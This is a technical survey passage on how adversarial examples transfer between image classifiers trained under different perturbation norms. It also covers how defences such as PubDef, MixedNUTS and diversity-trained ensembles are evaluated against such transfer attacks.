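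Many L-infinity attacks produce perturbations shorter in L2 than their budget allows. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, found that several attacks transfer better partly because their perturbations are 70% to 130% longer in L2 within the same L-infinity budget. With a budget of ε and n input values, the L2 length can't exceed ε√n, so the shortest perturbations they compared were at most 43% of that limit. At 43%, an ImageNet perturbation with a budget of 4/255 would have an L2 length of about 2.6, within a training radius of 3. Whether an L-infinity attack exceeds what an L2-trained target has learned to withstand therefore depends partly on the attack method.

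Length alone suggests that L-infinity attacks threaten B more than L2 attacks threaten A. The gradients suggest the opposite. In the linear approximation used earlier, a white-box L-infinity attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ and a white-box L2 attack raises it by ε‖g‖₂, where g is the network's input gradient. Adversarial training directly limits only one of these. The other can be larger, by a factor of at most

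$$\text{for A:}\;\; \frac{0.5\,\|g\|_2}{(8/255)\,\|g\|_1}\le 15.9 \qquad\qquad \text{for B:}\;\; \frac{(8/255)\,\|g\|_1}{0.5\,\|g\|_2}\le 3.5$$

A comes close to its limit if its gradient is concentrated on very few colour values. Suppose ‖g‖₁ is 10, so that an L-infinity attack of 8/255 raises the loss by 0.31. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, an L2 attack of 0.5 raises the loss by only 0.09. If it is spread evenly over just 30 values, the same L2 attack raises the loss by 0.91. L-infinity training penalises these two gradients equally because ‖g‖₁ is the same for both.

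The factors of 15.9 and 3.5 limit how exposed a target can be. They don't predict how often a transferred attack succeeds, because that also depends on how well the two networks' gradients match.

### Perturbation types that conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one kind of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. They used Tsipras and colleagues' simple model from the worked example, which has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 900 weak features that each average 0.1 times the label. The table gives the size of perturbation needed to bring a typical correctly classified example to the classifier's decision boundary. The L1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its changes.

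| Classifier | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the weak features | 0.1 | 3 | 90 |

An L-infinity attacker can change each of the 900 weak features by the full budget, while an L1 attacker has to divide the budget among them. An L1 budget of 2 barely affects the weak features' sum, which is typically 90, but it is enough to change the strong feature from 1 to −1.

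Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier in this model can do well against both an L-infinity attack of 0.2 and an L1 attack of 2. The reason is easy to follow with two sets of altered examples:

1. Take examples labelled +1 and lower every weak feature by 0.2. The weak features now average −0.1, while the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases.
2. Take examples labelled −1 and reverse only the strong feature. The weak features average −0.1 as before, and the strong feature is now +1 in 95% of cases.

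The two sets have the same distribution, so any label that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Every classifier therefore has an average error rate of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

They proved a similar result, with a slightly lower bound, for L-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image. A shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores the positions the strong feature might move to has only weak features left, and an L-infinity attack can reverse those.

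The proof doesn't cover the pair that matters most in practice, L-infinity and L2. In the example, the classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands both an L-infinity attack of size 0.2 and any L2 attack smaller than 1, so robustness to one norm need not conflict with robustness to the other.

The example also shows why white-box vulnerability doesn't imply transfer. Each classifier fails completely against attacks in the norm it isn't suited to. But the L1 attack on the strong-feature classifier changes only the strong feature, which the averaging classifier ignores, and the L-infinity attack on the averaging classifier has no effect on the strong-feature classifier. Real networks probably share some features, so a complete lack of transfer is unlikely.

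### White-box attacks from outside the threat model

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of perturbation: L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the coefficients that JPEG compression computes, and elastic deformations that shift pixels smoothly across the image. They then ran 32 targeted white-box attacks, using each kind of perturbation at six or seven sizes.

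Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly to other attacks. Training against the larger deformations generally raised accuracy under large deformations but lowered it under every other kind of attack. Kang and colleagues stress that testing at a single perturbation size can miss this effect, or make one kind of attack look stronger than another only because its perturbation budget is larger.

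L2 training carried over better than L-infinity training, with slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy under all the others. The choice of radii helps explain why the loss was small. Kang and colleagues compared an L-infinity radius of 1/255 with an L2 radius of 300/255, and doubled both together, so each L2 radius was 77% of the largest L2 norm that the matching L-infinity perturbation can have. For the usual pairs of radii in the earlier table, this figure is only 29% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet, so an L2-trained network may lose more accuracy there.

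Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tackled the problem of comparing sizes by asking people. Participants saw an original and an altered image one after the other and judged whether they were the same. Laidlaw and colleagues then set the budgets so that different kinds of perturbation were about equally noticeable. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes under white-box attacks:

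| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| Perceptual distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% |

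The L2 attack reduced the L-infinity network's accuracy by 78 points, while the L-infinity attack reduced the L2 network's accuracy by 29. The gradient norms allow this asymmetry. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2, the L-infinity network kept 19.2% accuracy under the L2 attack and the L2 network kept 39.5% under the L-infinity attack.

The last row of the table comes from training against a much wider threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the distance between two images by how differently a neural network's internal layers respond to them, a measure that matched people's judgements well. Training against the worst image within a given distance of the original produced a network that withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. The network never trained on any of the five. Within its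 own threat model, however, their strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

Tramèr and Boneh found a similar asymmetry with L1 on CIFAR-10. Their L-infinity network kept 71.0% accuracy at 4/255, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L-infinity and L1 for each image. The L1 network kept 53.1% against the same attacker.

In their MNIST results, an L-infinity network seemed to resist gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but attacks that used only its outputs reduced its accuracy to 11.3% at an L2 budget of 2. The threshold filters described earlier caused this, because they leave black pixels without a gradient that would lead PGD to a larger change. A perturbation made on another network might still push those pixels past the threshold. The transferred attack could then beat white-box PGD and raise the normalised transfer rate above 100%, which would be weak evidence of shared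 features.

Networks trained for different norms may still have much in common. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) fine-tuned networks robust in one norm to be robust in another, using three passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. A single pass gave every network some robustness in the new norm. Networks trained for L-infinity have very low L1 robustness, but after fine-tuning, one such ImageNet transformer reached 33.9% accuracy under L1 attacks. Such short training probably adapts existing features more than it learns new ones, in which case networks trained for different norms would share features that transferred attacks could exploit.

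### Same norm, different training radii

When two networks were trained under the same norm, the threat model with the smaller radius lies entirely inside the other. The target's training covers any attack within the target's own radius, whatever the source's radius was. However, an attack budget suited to a strongly robust source can far exceed the radius of a weakly robust target.

Springer and colleagues also ran their targeted attacks at 16/255 on ImageNet targets trained with an L2 radius of 3. The perturbations can have an L2 norm eight times that radius, yet adversarial examples from a standard source model did not transfer. Transfer success rose substantially with the source's training radius.

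Against standard convolutional targets, by contrast, success peaked at a source radius of about 0.1 and then fell. The best source for attacking a strongly robust target is therefore more robust than the best source for attacking a standard one. The worked example suggests that this is because a source trained with a larger radius relies less on weak features and more on the strong one, which is the only feature a strongly robust target uses.

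All the sources and targets were trained for L2, so this experiment separates the effect of the radius from that of the training norm. It also shows that an L-infinity attack can transfer between two L2-trained networks, at least at a large budget. However, the sources and targets came from one collection of pretrained networks, and a shared training recipe may have helped the attack transfer.

### Per-image and universal perturbations

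Two threat models can also differ even when they share a norm and a radius. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, whereas PGD computes a new one for each image. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network against universal perturbations of up to 8/255. They kept one pattern throughout training and updated it after each batch to raise the network's loss.

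They then ran ordinary 20-step PGD on several wide ResNets and tried the results on the others. The table gives each target's accuracy, with the white-box attack for comparison:

| Target's training | No attack | Standard source | Per-image source | Universal source | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | – | 77.4% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image PGD | 87.3% | 84.1% | – | 76.3% | 45.8% |
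| Universal | 93.5% | 90.0% | 70.4% | – | 17.2% |

Attacks transferred in both directions between the two adversarially trained networks, and did a similar share of the white-box damage each way. Attacks made on the universal network lowered the per-image network's accuracy by 11 points, or 26% of the white-box damage. Attacks made on the per-image network lowered the universal network's accuracy by 23 points, or 30% of the white-box damage. Attacks made on the standard network did only 8% of the white-box damage to the per-image network and 5% to the universal network.

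Mądry and colleagues' results gave 62% for two per-image networks, more than twice the figure for attacks from the universal network on the per-image network. The different threat models may explain part of that gap. But the universal network was also much less robust to PGD than a per-image network, and attacks from a less robust source would probably transfer less well to a robust target. The attacks also used different numbers of steps.

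The results on the standard network fit this explanation. Attacks from the universal source reduced its accuracy to 22.0%, compared with 77.4% for attacks from the per-image source. Similarly, in Springer and colleagues' tests, attacks from slightly robust sources transferred better than those from strongly robust ones. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that attackers could make their source universally robust.

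*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained against another pair of threat models. One network had ordinary L2 training with a radius of 2. The other trained on perturbations of up to 2 in the foreground of the image and up to 20 in the background, where people are less likely to notice them. The second threat model includes every perturbation that the first allows.

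The network with the wider threat model typically resisted adversarial examples from both the standard network and the L2-trained one, even when the attack used the larger background budget. This is the desired result when the target's threat model contains the source's. The evidence is limited because the test set had only 100 images and all the networks started from the same pretrained weights.

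An attack can also weaken when only the training method differs between the two models. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran 100-step PGD at 4/255 on an adversarially trained network and tested the resulting images on the network they had trained with a gradient penalty. That network kept 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% when they ran PGD on it directly.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published table showing how well adversarial examples transfer among networks trained against L1, L2, L-infinity and spatial attacks. The large recent studies don't make this comparison. Awad and colleagues, for example, trained all 36 of their robust networks against L-infinity attacks, and Wang and colleagues compared robust classifiers only at L-infinity budgets.

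The networks for a first version already exist. By 2021, RobustBench's downloadable CIFAR-10 collection included 39 networks for L-infinity and 17 for L2. Croce and colleagues measured transfer within the collection, but their summary separates the networks only into robust and non-robust. It also reports strong transfer from non-robust to robust networks and poor transfer in the opposite direction, the reverse of what the experiments described earlier found. Swapped source and target labels would explain the contradiction.

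A useful experiment would take at least two L-infinity networks and two L2 networks with the same architecture, training data and research group, but different starting weights. The researchers would run both L-infinity and L2 attacks on every network, at several budgets, and test the resulting images on every other network. That gives eight combinations of source norm, target norm and attack norm. A source network with standard training would give the lower baseline, and a second network trained for the target's own norm would give the upper one. The researchers would measure success only on images that all the networks first classified correctly, and would normalise the rates using strong white-box attacks in both norms, including some that don't rely on gradients.

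The training norm would hardly matter for transfer if an L2 attack on an L-infinity source fooled an L2 target as often as the same attack on another L2 source. If it did no better than an attack from a standard source, then using a source robust in one norm would give an attacker almost no help against a target robust in another. Researchers could also convert an L-infinity source to L2 with a few passes of fine-tuning and measure its transfer to L2 targets before and after, which would keep the architecture and most of the training history unchanged.

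## What does weak transfer mean for building and testing defences?

A network can withstand nearly every attack transferred from standard networks and still have no protection against an attacker who has its weights. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 88.6% accuracy under the most damaging of 264 transfer attacks, but white-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. The single-step adversarially trained networks described earlier also resisted attacks from standard networks much better than they resisted white-box PGD.

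A transfer attack tries only one perturbation per image, whereas a robust network has to withstand every allowed perturbation. Perturbations from standard classifiers are an especially easy test because they mostly push the image in directions that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to.

### Gradient masking

White-box tests can also mislead because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients give the attacker little or no useful direction even though harmful perturbations exist nearby. Multiplying all of a standard network's scores by 100 can cause this. The predicted labels stay the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. But if the correct label used to lead by 5, it now leads by 500, and the probability of any other label is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.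 An attacker can instead run PGD on a copy without the multiplication, and the resulting images fool both versions.

In this example the transfer attack beats the white-box attack, which is the usual warning sign that the white-box attack is too weak. A white-box attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget, including the transferred one. If transferred perturbations cause more errors on the same images, the white-box search has missed some that work, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. The Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks failed this test because a one-step attack from another network caused more errors than the one-step white-box attack. A difference of a percentage point or two may only mean that PGD got stuck on a few images.

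Withstanding transfer attacks proves little if they all come from standard models, because those attacks might have failed anyway. A better test adds attacks from adversarially trained models and one that needs no gradients, such as Square. Djilani and colleagues describe an early case in which adversarial training with small perturbations masked a network's gradients. A black-box attack got past this defence by doubling the perturbation budget. Training with larger perturbations improved robustness.

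Defences that clean the image before classification can cause a similar problem. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, which makes exact gradients expensive to compute. Wang and colleagues first ran PGD on a ResNet-50 without the purifier, at a budget of 4/255. The resulting images fooled the network behind DiffPure only 6.0% of the time. They then computed attacks through a simpler purifier with three denoising steps:

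| How the attacker computed the gradient | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|
| Through the classifier only | 6.0% |
| Through the simpler purifier, treating it as if it left the image unchanged | 15.8% |
| Through the simpler purifier, using its actual gradient | 63.6% |

These results show that much of DiffPure's apparent robustness depended on the attacker using a poor gradient. None of the attacks used DiffPure's own gradients, so this isn't a direct comparison with a white-box attack.

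### Training against public models

PubDef deliberately protects only against transfer attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can download public models but can't train a new one or send the target many queries, and that the defender keeps the target's weights secret. They train the target to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L(\theta,x+\delta_i,y)\Big]$$

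where δ_i is a perturbation computed with PGD on public model i, and π_i is the weight given to that model. In adversarial training the perturbations depend on the current weights θ, but here they don't. The defender can compute them once, in advance. For 50 passes through the data, Sitawarin and colleagues put the total cost at about half that of adversarial training.

The choice of public models matters. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups by training method: standard, L-infinity adversarial, L2 adversarial, and training for resistance to image corruptions such as noise. They used one model from each group on CIFAR-10, and one from each group except L2 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They then ran eleven attack methods on 24 public models and reported accuracy under the worst combination:

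| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The ImageNet comparison probably exaggerates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table is also one of the 24 public source models, so the strongest attack on it may have been a white-box attack rather than a transfer attack. Its accuracy of 36.2% is close to the 35.0% robust accuracy that Djilani and colleagues list for this network at 4/255. The same overlap seems to affect CIFAR-100 but not CIFAR-10, so PubDef's lead of about 20 points on CIFAR-10 is more reliable.

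PubDef worked well against attacks it hadn't been trained on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the four training attacks and 88.6% under the worst of all 264. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations occupy only a small part of the space of allowed changes, so a few examples are enough to learn from.

Their measurements also show that networks trained for different norms produce related perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between perturbations was 0.23 within the L-infinity group, 0.24 within the L2 group and 0.17 between the two, compared with 0.04 within the standard group. But the groups aren't interchangeable. Leaving the L2 source out of training reduced PubDef's accuracy from 88.6% to 60.1%, while leaving out the L-infinity source reduced it only to 80.6%.

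PubDef is weak against attackers who don't fit its assumptions. With 1,000 queries per image, the Square attack reduced PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each query raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, but it also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker who steals the weights or trains a private source model could also get around the defence.

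### Mixing a standard and a robust network

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine two networks, as Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do in *MixedNUTS*. The combined classifier gives label i the probability

$$p_{\text{mix}}(i)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(i)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(i),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le 1$$

where p_std and p_rob are the two networks' probabilities. Suppose the robust network's first choice leads its second by a margin m. In the worst case the standard network puts all its probability on another label, which shifts the comparison by 1 − α. The robust network's lead contributes at least αm, so its choice is certain to win if

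$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25. If the robust network assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the mixture outputs "cat" even if an attack makes the standard network assign 100% to "dog". If the robust network assigns 55% and 35%, the margin is only 0.20, and the same attack makes the mixture output "dog", by 48% to 44%.

The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues increase this difference by transforming the robust network's scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. They choose these numbers and α so that the robust network keeps the required margin on most of the attacked images it gets right, but on as few as possible of the clean images it gets wrong. The standard network can then correct many of the mistakes on clean images. Standard networks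 can be extremely confident in wrong answers under attack, so they give the standard network's first choice a probability of 100%. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best unmixed robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower.

On ImageNet, such a mixture ranks second on RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues nevertheless found it easier to fool than much simpler robust networks with several attacks from standard sources. The table gives success rates at 4/255:

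| Target | AutoAttack | Momentum (MI) | Random resizing (DI) | Gradient smoothing (TI) | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 25.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Robust Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Three robust ResNets | 42.9–50.5% | 1.3–1.7% | 1.4–2.2% | 2.3–2.8% | 2.3–2.9% | 2.4–2.8% |

Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixture is vulnerable because its standard network is likely to resemble the attacker's source model. Under the mixing rule, a transferred perturbation that fools the standard network can change the mixture's answer wherever the robust network's margin is too small, even if the perturbation barely affects the robust network. Images that the robust network gets wrong and the standard network corrects are especially exposed, so the mixture may lose some of its extra clean accuracy first.

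Attacks from robust sources fit this explanation. The momentum attack from a robust source fooled the mixture on 7.6% of images and Swin-L on 8.9%, so the mixture was no longer the easier target. LGV was an exception, fooling the mixture on 4.9% of images and Swin-L on 1.6%, but its extra training had removed the source's robustness.

AutoAttack still succeeds against the mixture far more often than any transferred attack, so the mixture doesn't show the warning sign of gradient masking. Its weakness is small in absolute terms. A defender could try to reduce it by using a PubDef-trained network as the standard half, since the mixing method doesn't depend on how that network was trained.

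### Do public robust models endanger private ones?

Awad and colleagues warn that as more developers use adversarial training, attackers gain better models for crafting adversarial examples, which puts the whole "ecosystem" at risk. Wang and colleagues argue that a public robust model could expose private models trained in similar ways to attack, and that switching randomly between defences might not help.

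Public robust models help attackers, but Awad and colleagues measured the large drop in accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues found that attacks between robust classifiers succeeded only about 6% of the time at 4/255.

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a developer is better off with a robust network than a standard one, even if attackers have a robust network too. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments, the momentum attack fooled a standard network on 51.6% of images when the adversarial examples were made using a standard source network. When both source and target were robust, the rate was 7.6% to 12.4% across four targets.

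A low success rate per image may still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each image has an independent 5.8% chance of success, an attacker with 20 images has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.4% rate from a standard source, the chance is 8%. The difference matters less where a single failed attempt exposes the attacker, as it might in a login system.

Suppose a defender switches randomly among Wang and colleagues' four robust classifiers, picking one for each image. The attacker's best single source is ViT-B. Adversarial examples made on it fool ViT-B itself on 42.0% of images and the other three classifiers on 7.4%, 1.6% and 5.4%, an average of 14.1% across the four. For the defender, that is much better than always using ViT-B, but no better than always using ConvNeXt-B, on which white-box PGD succeeds 14.2% of the time. An attacker who optimised one perturbation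 against all four would probably succeed more often.

The warning is more convincing for closely related systems. Attacks transferred very well between robust CLIP encoders that probably share starting weights, and between purifiers placed in front of the same classifier. A company that fine-tunes a public robust encoder may gain little protection by keeping the result secret.

Developers rarely measure whether their defences could help black-box attackers. Djilani and colleagues examined the top 20 ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of the developers had considered this. Awad and colleagues propose testing both how well a new robust model resists attacks and how well attacks made on it transfer to other models.

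### Training for diversity

Wang and colleagues also call for defences with different weaknesses, so that breaking one doesn't break the rest. Existing methods for creating this diversity mostly train several networks as a group, or ensemble, and combine their outputs. The aim is for enough of the networks to stay correct when a perturbation fools one of them.

DVERGE trains each ensemble member on adversarial examples made from the other members and encourages the members' internal features to differ. TRS penalises the cosine similarity between members' input gradients and the length of those gradients. In the linear approximation used earlier, these two quantities determine how much damage a transferred attack does.

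Sitawarin and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 against the same public transfer attacks as PubDef:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| One adversarially trained network | 85.3% | 68.8% |

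Diversity training alone gave some protection, but much less than adversarial training. Combining the two didn't beat a single adversarially trained network, except with TRS on CIFAR-100, where the combination reached 39.1% against the single network's 32.8%. However, the attacks used on the single network may have been computed on that same network.

One possible reason is that these methods make the members differ from each other, not from the public models an attacker would use. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore trained one network to have gradients that differ from those of a set of fixed public models. It reached 49.9%, better than ordinary TRS but far below PubDef, which trains on the transferred perturbations.

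Robustness may also limit how much networks can differ. In the worked example, standard classifiers can avoid sharing a weakness by using different weak features, but robust classifiers must all use the one strong feature. Photographs contain more than one strong feature, so robust networks could in principle rely on different ones, though each would then have less evidence for its answer.
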